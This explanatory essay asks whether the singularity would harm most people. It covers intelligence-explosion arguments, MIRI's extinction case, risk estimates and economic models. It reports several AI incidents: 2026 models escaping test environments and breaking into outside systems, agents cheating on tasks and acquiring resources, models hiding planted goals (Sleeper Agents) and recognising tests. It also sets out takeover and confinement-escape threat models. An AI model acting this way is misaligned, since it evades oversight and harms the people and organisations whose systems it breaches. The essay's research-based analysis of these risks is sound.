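# Would the singularity leave most people worse off, and should it be prevented, delayed or hastened?

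## What is the singularity, and what would it mean for most people to lose?

The technological singularity is a transition in which artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses human ability in every area and change becomes too fast for people to steer or foresee. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* traces the word to mathematics, where it means a point at which a graphed equation goes to infinity and stops giving meaningful results. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. In technology, it means a point beyond which the usual ways of forecasting fail.

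Some people who expect such a transition think it will end disease and make everybody rich. Others think it will kill most of humanity, leave most people alive but poor, or hand all power to machines or to the few people who control them. These forecasts are part of a dispute over whether governments and AI companies should prevent, delay or hasten the singularity.

### The idea and its terms

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the core argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems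 improving AI. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

The word "singularity" was already in use in the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress so fast that human affairs as people knew them could not go on. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later connected the word to Good's argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed for several routes to it, including computer networks that "wake up" and biological improvement of the human brain, though the dispute today is almost entirely about AI.

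McDonald's *The scary, scary singularity*, an August 2026 essay, explains the mechanism through economic history. For centuries, more people produced more ideas, and the better technology that resulted fed more people. This loop made the world economy double faster and faster. The doubling that began in 1600 took about 210 years, while the one that ended in the mid-1960s took about 15. Then people began having fewer children, which broke the loop, and doubling times settled at around 20 years. AI systems able to do research would restart the loop, because a company can add AI researchers by building data centres, and those researchers can improve both their own software and the chips it runs on.

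Whether such a loop leads to an explosion depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of AI ability takes a year, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling needs the same amount of work as the last, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and infinitely many would fit inside two years. If each needs twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes a year, which is fast growth but not an explosion. If each needs three times as much, each doubling takes longer than the last. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, without addressing how quickly research gets harder. Even in the fastest case, shortages of chips, energy or experimental data would stop the explosion well before AI ability became infinite.

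Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Speed alone might take a system part of the way from AGI to superintelligence, but Vinge doubted that speed was the important part. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to a single human insight. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. Good's condition that the machine be docile is an early statement of the alignment problem.

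By December 2026 AI systems were doing original research and some of the work of improving themselves. McDonald gives examples from that summer. The model Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was on a 1998 list of eighteen problems of great importance for the next century's mathematics. An internal OpenAI model solved ten major problems in mathematics and computer science, and OpenAI had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make its own code more efficient, which saved a fifth of its server costs. But developers did not always keep these systems under control. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, recount that in July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. Days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on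 a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took him to mean that AI could now improve itself, which is a weaker condition than Vinge's. Riemer and Peter think Altman is wrong, and in the full sense of the word he is, because AI did not yet surpass people at everything and McDonald could find no sign that it had sped up world economic growth.

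Enough can be known about the world after a singularity to ask who would lose by it, even if much of that world is unforeseeable. People build these systems, choose what to train into them and write the laws on who owns them, and these choices affect what comes afterwards. Vinge wrote that old models "must be discarded", but he also thought people had the freedom to set the initial conditions. Some features of the result are also easy to describe however strange the technology is, such as whether people are alive and can afford food.

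### Death, poverty and loss of power

A loss condition, a term borrowed from games, here means an outcome of the singularity that leaves a person worse off than if nobody had built superintelligence. "Most people" means more than half of those alive when the singularity comes.

The clearest way for most people to lose would be to die. Vinge named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility, and added that it might not be the scariest. Writers on the subject use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. But most people could die, and so lose, without either of these happening.

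Robots could make people poor without being hostile. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond human reach. People who could not afford the necessities of life would be "squeezed out of existence". Moravec thought governments could delay this by using taxes to support people in high style on what the robots produce, "perhaps for a long while", so the outcome would depend on politics as much as on technology.

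Disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's ability to influence what happens to them, whether to AI systems or to a few other people. Joy found both versions in a passage that troubled him, written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, and quoted in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people, and Joy thought his acts criminally insane but felt he had to answer the reasoning. In the first version, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society is too complicated for anyone to run without them and turning them off "would amount to suicide". In the second, a tiny elite controls the machines and no longer needs anybody else's work. The elite might exterminate everyone else or look after them kindly, and everyone else would have no say in the decision.

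*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) divides expert opinion in a similar way. Under the "extinction doctrine", humanity loses control of superintelligence and dies out or is permanently subjugated. Under the "dominance doctrine", whoever builds superintelligence first gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much human work but leaves the economic and political order recognisable, with unemployment and concentrated wealth among the dangers. Amadori and colleagues note that many experts hedge across these views.

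One loss can also lead to another. A worker whose labour nobody needs loses both an income and the power to strike. Someone rich but powerless stays rich only as long as the powerful allow it. Kaczynski called people in this second position domestic animals. Anyone who values self-government for its own sake will agree that they have lost a great deal, but for someone who cares only about comfort and safety, whether they have lost depends on how long the arrangement is likely to last.

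### Worse off than what?

Whether a person loses from the singularity can depend on what we compare their outcome with. Suppose someone's income is 50 today and ordinary progress would raise it to 70 over twenty years. With superintelligence it rises only to 60, when an equal share of output would be 500. This person is better off than today, worse off than without superintelligence, and gets a small fraction of what fairness might demand.

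Today's life is the easiest standard to measure, but using it counts medicine and growth that would have come anyway as benefits of superintelligence. A fair share of the gains is a standard of justice, and someone can get far less than that and still live much better than before. The relevant comparison for deciding whether to build superintelligence is life without it, since that is what prevention would leave us with. This comparison is also the hardest to make, because nobody can observe that life. It would not be safe, since everyone alive would keep ageing and wars and epidemics would continue.

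Good's paper opened with a claim of this type, that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, connects the claim to the Cold War, when a world without such a machine looked likely to destroy itself. In a short autobiographical note for an award in 1998, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines.

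Averages can also mislead. Suppose 100 people start with 10 units of wealth each, and afterwards one has 10,000 and the other 99 have 5 each. Total wealth has risen from 1,000 to 10,495 and the mean from 10 to about 105, but the median, the amount held by the person in the middle, has halved, and 99 of the 100 people are worse off. Restoring them to their old position would cost 495, less than 5% of the winner's fortune, so forecasts of great abundance do not by themselves show who gains.

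The median can also mislead when people die. If 60 of the 100 people are killed and the remaining 40 have 50 each, the median among the living is five times what it was.

### Probable losses and bad gambles

People often confuse two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that most people will probably lose, meaning that the probability of that outcome is above one half. The second is that building superintelligence is a bad gamble, which depends on the size of the possible losses and gains as well as their probability.

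The probability that most people lose can be split in two:

P(most lose) = P(most die) + P(most survive) × P(most are worse off, given survival)

"Most die" covers deaths that the transition causes, and everything else falls under "most survive". The last factor must count anyone who has died as worse off. Otherwise the sum would leave out a world where 30 people in 100 died and 25 more fell into poverty, even though 55 had lost.

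Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that most people die and a 40% chance that most are worse off if they survive. The chance that most people lose is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, which is more than half even though each outcome is unlikely on its own. Someone who puts the risk of mass death at only 2% would have to put the other chance at about 49% to reach the same conclusion, so for optimists about alignment the answer depends almost entirely on wages, ownership and power.

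Now suppose that superintelligence carries a 10% risk of killing everyone and otherwise makes everyone better off. Everyone would probably gain, but a person who goes by expected value should accept the risk only if the gain is worth more than a ninth of what death would take away, because the gain is nine times as likely as the loss. For someone with 45 good years ahead, the gain would have to be worth more than five extra good years. A doubled income might not be worth that much, but a cure for ageing would be worth far more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom based a 2026 paper on this trade-off between the risk of death and a longer life.

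People might also accept a gamble that most of them will probably lose. Suppose the singularity kills nobody, and there is a 60% chance that it cuts everyone's income by a tenth and a 40% chance that it brings cures for all the major diseases. A patient with a fatal illness would take that bet at once, and many healthy people might too.

### How the dispute took shape

Vinge thought that trying to prevent the singularity was hopeless. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that banning one only ensures somebody else gets it first. He had no more faith in confining the machine, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to think of "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

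Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, did not accept that the singularity was inevitable. In an essay published in 2000, he wrote that he feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30% risk of human extinction, and Kurzweil's belief that we have "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international conventions on biological and chemical arms. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because few companies stood to make money from biological weapons. Joy acknowledged that enforcement would need inspection on an unprecedented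 scale, in commercial laboratories and in cyberspace, and that this would conflict with privacy and the protection of trade secrets. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, a reply published in May 2000, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic.

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected the quarrel over whether to build ultraintelligent machines, which he called "artilects", to end in war. In 1989, his *What If AI Succeeds?* called for a world conference on the question. By August 1997, Finney's *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* was using de Garis's names for the two camps, Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who want to stop them. In de Garis's *The Artilect War*, the fullest account of the dispute, Cosmists regard creating higher beings as humanity's destiny and count on commercial and military rivalry to carry the work forward. Terrans answer that a superior species might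 treat people as pests, and that Cosmists are gambling with the lives of others who never agreed to it. A third group, the Cyborgs, hope to escape the choice by becoming artilects themselves.

De Garis predicted that billions would die in this war, but he got the figure by extending a curve of past war deaths, which is very weak evidence. He also used to ask his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of being wiped out, and the votes ranged from 60/40 to 40/60. They had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, so we can't infer much about the public from their votes. He noticed, though, that most of them felt torn, as he did.

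Eliezer Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the singularity and later came to oppose hastening it. *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996) announced a web page whose "Interim Meaning Of Life" was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Three years later, *The Plan to Singularity* proposed an institution for reaching it, and the Singularity Institute followed in July 2000. In a later essay, *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky explained that he had grown up believing that caution kills more people than it saves. The essay cites an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000. This is a good argument about medicines, because regulators can withdraw a drug after it harms some patients, but it applies poorly to the singularity, where a mistake could leave nobody to correct it.

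Yudkowsky's first doubts came in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about weapons made with nanotechnology, when he realised that the survival of intelligent life from Earth was at stake. He concluded that AI had to come even sooner, so that it arrived before nanotechnology. He came to see AI itself as the danger only over the following years. The institute changed course with him. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In 2023 he called for a shutdown of large AI training runs, and he has since argued in a book with Nate Soares that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

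Supporters of prevention, such as Yudkowsky, want to stop the development of superintelligence indefinitely or until its builders can meet strict conditions. Supporters of pacing want to limit how fast more capable AI arrives without stopping it entirely, for example through the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which McDonald describes as a deal under which American and Chinese inspectors would monitor each other's data centres. Supporters of acceleration want advanced AI sooner, or oppose measures that would slow it, because they expect the results to be "hugely positive", in Altman's words, and because they count each year of waiting as a loss.

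## How likely is it that superintelligent AI would kill most people?

The best-known argument that superintelligence would kill nearly everyone comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's president, set it out in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their claim covers only superintelligence built with present methods or "anything remotely like" them, as quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, so it leaves room for a safe superintelligence built much later with far better methods. MIRI's essay *The Problem*, from the same year, gives a shorter version. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

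MIRI expects AI to pass human ability quickly because this has already happened in narrower fields. In about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Developers can also enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips, while the width of the birth canal limits the size of the human brain.

The rest of the argument has four premises. Training does not reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend. Almost any goal is easier for a system to reach if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. And the first serious failure could leave nobody alive to learn from it.

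### Does training produce the intended goals?

Developers train a modern AI model using a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well. They don't write its goals in by hand, and they can't read its goals from the numbers afterwards. A good score doesn't reveal the goals either, because it measures behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. For example, a model whose goal is to help people and a model whose goal is to get high ratings will act alike as long as helping people earns high ratings.

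MIRI's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat rather than a wish to spread their genes. That taste led our ancestors to nourishing food, but it went wrong once people could invent junk food. MIRI expects training to similarly give an AI system goals that merely correlated with good scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards the answers human raters prefer, already produces flattery, and it fails once raters can no longer tell whether an answer is good.

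The analogy with evolution is weaker than MIRI makes it. Evolution had no intentions and could not test its products or revise them halfway through, whereas developers choose the training data, examine the model at every stage and retrain it when they dislike what they find. They also start from human writing, which contains a detailed picture of what people value, and the resulting models mostly do what users ask. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to be full of evidence. They have an interest in the matter, since they run a company that works on automating jobs, but their charge that the theory is unfalsifiable has some force, because bad behaviour by a model seems to confirm it and good behaviour can be explained as the model waiting for its chance.

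MIRI replies that a model can pass an ethics test without caring about ethics. It also argues that good behaviour from a weak system is little evidence of good goals, since a system with bad goals and enough understanding would behave well until it could seize power. In the "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a model with secret instructions that it kept hidden during evaluations. The model also reasoned, clumsily, about when to lie. Because the researchers had planted the instructions, the experiment showed that hidden aims can survive testing, but not that they arise on their own.

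MIRI's reply shows that good behaviour is poor evidence of good goals, but not that the goals are bad. If nobody can tell what a trained system would do with great power, the premise deserves a substantial probability. Being certain of it would require a further argument, which MIRI makes mostly by analogy.

### Would the wrong goals be deadly?

A superintelligence could be dangerous without hating anyone. MIRI compares it to the chess program Stockfish, which captures its opponent's pieces because this helps it win. The comparison relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals call for the same intermediate steps. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paper clips can both use more energy and more computers. Neither will reach its goal if somebody switches it off or gives it a new goal, so both have a reason to prevent this. MIRI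 pairs this idea with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

MIRI describes three ways people would then die. The system might take the air, water, sunlight and land that people need. It might kill people because they could build a rival superintelligence. Or it might kill them as a side effect, if its factories multiplied so fast that their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months.

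*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects both instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis for any intelligence that acts in the real world. Its argument rests on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts bear on the consequences of an action. A machine that had to check them all would never act. This objection is less persuasive than it would have been ten years ago, because AI agents now finish software tasks that take a skilled person hours, even in unpredictable settings. The frame problem has not stopped them from pursuing goals at that scale.

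A more practical objection is that useful AI systems don't have to pursue anything without limit. A system asked to repair a program can stop when the program works. MIRI answers that long projects keep running into obstacles, so a system that completes them must tend to get around whatever is in the way, including people. Companies are trying to build this persistence because customers will pay for it. This explains why dangerous systems are likely to exist, but not why every powerful system must be dangerous.

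The argument that an AI takeover would lead to mass death is weaker than the argument that an AI with bad goals would take over. Earth receives roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine civilisation that spread through the solar system could leave people their planet while giving up very little. Even a weak preference for human survival, learned from human writing, might be enough. Some optimists also cite the economist David Ricardo, who showed that a party that is better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI points out that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars; horses survived to the extent that people were fond of them.

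MIRI is right about trade, but the horses also show that a displaced species can survive if those in control feel a little affection for it. A takeover that left most people alive would still be a disaster, since they might never regain any say over their lives. But because such a takeover is possible, the chance that AI kills most people must be lower than the chance that AI takes over.

### Could it win, and would anyone get a second try?

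MIRI asks us to imagine superintelligent AI as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than we do. They would do nearly two hundred years of thinking every week. If they fought us, they would win for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

Fast thinking alone would not give an AI weapons, however. Experiments and factories take time, and humanity would begin the conflict with all the power stations and armies. MIRI concedes part of this, noting that a car a hundred times faster would not make a shopping trip a hundred times quicker. But it argues that a fast-thinking AI would rely on careful simulation and few tests, as designers of space probes do, and would favour tiny machines or engineered microbes because they multiply quickly. Nor would the AI have to break into the economy, because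 companies give AI systems access to the world to make money from them.

Other AI systems might help defend us. If a dozen companies have systems of similar ability, and people use some of them to watch the others, no single system has the lead of a modern army over a medieval one. MIRI considers it unsound to rely on unaligned AI systems, and such systems might cooperate with one another against us. This premise is strong if one system leaps ahead in weeks and much weaker if many systems improve together over decades.

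Engineers normally make things safe by learning from their failures. The fourth premise, which MIRI argues for, is that this can't work for a superintelligence. Tests in which a system has no real chance of taking over don't reveal what it would do if it had one, just as you can't learn whether somebody would abuse high office by watching them play a board game.

But weaker systems also fail, and people can learn from those failures, although they can't rehearse the final step to superintelligence. The escapes and break-ins of 2026 were such failures, and they had some effect. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training afterwards to improve safety. MIRI answers that a repair that works on a weak system may not work on a strong one, and that clumsy early misbehaviour can persuade observers that the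 danger is small.

### What happens when the premises are multiplied?

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke an argument of this kind into six premises about the years up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
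|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
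| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith stressed that the numbers were rough, and by 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. If we treat both as certain and keep the other estimates in the table, the result is about 10%.

Small differences of opinion change the final figure a lot. Answering 90% to all six questions gives 53%, while answering 30% gives 0.07%.

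Yudkowsky has long argued that this method of multiplying probabilities produces numbers that are too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People forget that each probability should assume the earlier premises are true. If misaligned systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, we would know that safeguards work badly, and we should expect the next one to fail as well. Someone who pictures today's world at every step will keep multiplying by numbers that are too small.

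Soares also argued in 2022 that the calculation should multiply the chances of the things needed for survival, because he thinks disaster is the default and survival needs many things to go right. If it needs five things, each with a 60% chance, humanity has about an 8% chance of surviving. Multiplying probabilities made Carlsmith's estimate of disaster low, but here it puts the chance of disaster at about 92%. Neither approach is neutral, because Soares's assumes that no single success, such as a reliable test for hidden goals, would be enough for survival, and Carlsmith's assumes that all six of his steps are necessary for disaster.

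Carlsmith's 5% is not an estimate of the chance that most people die. It excludes catastrophes after 2070 and those in which people deliberately use AI to kill, but it includes outcomes in which machines rule and most people survive.

### What do experts and forecasters estimate?

The largest survey of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, covered 2,778 people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

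AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey explains that the question had four versions, one of which had a median answer of 10% instead of 5%. That version asked only about catastrophes caused by a failure to control AI. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so many respondents were probably giving an impression rather than calculating.

Forecasting panels answer more precise questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, with subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked experts on its current panel, between May 19 and June 10, 2026, for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave one answer for a world where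 AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and another for a world where progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds the forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions.

| Forecasters | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
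| Tournament experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction, by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction, by 2100 | 0.4% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |
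| Metaculus users, March 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction, by 2100 | about 3% |

All of these are medians except the Metaculus figure, which is a mean. The panel's 10% is the most useful, because its rapid scenario comes close to a singularity. But that figure also covers catastrophes that most people would survive, such as one that killed one person in eight. In the 2022 tournament, the experts thought extinction about a quarter as likely as a catastrophe of that size. If the same ratio held for the 2026 panel, its experts would put extinction at 2.5% in the rapid scenario, and the chance that most people die between 2.5% and 10%.

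Forecasters have tended to expect slower progress than they got. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted in April and May that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours by May 8. This is a reason to give more weight to the rapid scenario, with its fivefold higher risk, though it isn't direct evidence of danger.

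### Why do the estimates run from under 1% to over 90%?

Individual experts differ far more than these medians do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, Yudkowsky above 95%, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, at 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks the probability is effectively zero.

Estimates vary partly because people are answering different questions. Many give no date, and some mean extinction while others include any permanent loss of control. MIRI's figure is conditional on governments not stepping in, while most survey respondents presumably allow for the chance that they will. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the risk at 10% over the next twenty years, and on another occasion said he really thought it was above 50%.

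Estimates also depend on who is asked. When the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard was asked nearly the same question as the AI researchers, its median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median. People who go to such an event are often worried already. Researchers who have never studied the argument may be biased the other way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas. This doesn't prove them wrong, since people who find an argument silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary.

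*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the same question as the AI researchers. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. But their agreement adds very little evidence, because the models learned from what people have written, including these surveys.

People still disagree after discussing the question at length. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 experts and forecasters debated the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group began at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and neither moved much. They then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Much of their dispute was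 about how soon AI could do such damage. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years, and included collapses in population or wellbeing, the sceptics said 30% and the worried group 40%.

None of these groups has a record of predicting extinctions, so their exact numbers deserve little trust. Even so, the sceptics' estimate of a fraction of a percent requires strong evidence that at least one premise is almost certainly false, and nobody has produced such evidence. MIRI's 90% requires every premise to be nearly certain, and the objections about goals and about sparing people are too strong to allow that.

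### What does the behaviour of real systems add?

Both sides argued mostly from theory until 2026, when they could observe relevant behaviour in AI systems. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of agents that summer coordinating to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, but the description comes from the people most invested in the prediction.

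Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. An attack on what a model believes to be a practice target is weak evidence that it would rebel. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a case that is harder to dismiss. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

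These failures were serious but appear to have been rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no further case as severe as its own four. The search could only find misbehaviour that left visible traces, and most of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do much harm.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the company's overall case for safety. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known misalignment would do little harm, and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. The limitations it lists include that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

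Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from these models was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

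This is reassuring about 2026 but not about superintelligence, which by definition would lack the limitations METR relied on. Evidence from real systems so far partly supports the premises about goals and power, but it doesn't test the premise that a superintelligence would win.

### What if superintelligence never arrives suddenly?

The extinction argument is much weaker if AI improves slowly enough for people to keep correcting it. The fullest case for expecting this is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

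Their argument distinguishes between inventing better AI methods, developing products that use them, and getting people and firms to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the large effects on society to take decades. They reject the idea of a fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. In a world with advanced AI, they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems. They recommend making society resilient to many kinds of failure, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

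By late 2026 AI was solving famous problems in mathematics but had not visibly sped up world economic growth, which is the sort of delay Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also leans toward their view. Its experts thought it most likely, at 35%, that AI's effect by 2040 would be comparable to that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity. But they gave another 35% chance to a larger effect, on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans. Their median date for AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all desk work was 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century.

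Slow adoption is a much weaker reply to the extinction argument than to forecasts of sudden unemployment. The models that broke into Hugging Face came out of a test environment, before any ordinary business had adopted them. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that gradual impacts don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. Unlike electricity, which also spread gradually, AI can look for ways around its safety controls.

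Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to estimate probabilities. A reader could accept their picture as the most likely future and still think there was a 10% chance of catastrophe. Narayanan named the main exception in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

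By November there were signs that this exception might be close. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. Automated AI research could speed up inside a few companies even if hospitals and factories were slow to adopt AI. According to Cotra, there is still no settled method for measuring whether the resulting systems would try to escape human control.

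## Would people still be able to earn a living?

People who survive the singularity will still need an income, and most adults today get theirs from work. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people could move to others. AGI with capable robots could do the new tasks too, so two centuries of rising wages are a weaker guide to the future than usual. Economists have turned to models instead, but their results differ on whether wages would rise, stagnate or fall too low to live on.

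In all the models, a worker in a competitive market earns roughly what one more worker adds to output. A machine that can do somebody's job therefore doesn't automatically cut that person's wage to zero, because the machine costs something to run and could be used for other work.

### Wages and the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. (Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.) Each job can then be measured by how much computing power a machine needs to do what one person does in the same time. Bookkeeping might need little, and comforting a grieving family a great deal.

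Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, growing food, moving goods and doing science, is essential for continued economic growth. If the amount stayed fixed while everything else expanded, its value would rise without limit. Supplementary work is useful, but growth can continue without more of it. Restrepo's examples include the arts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics.

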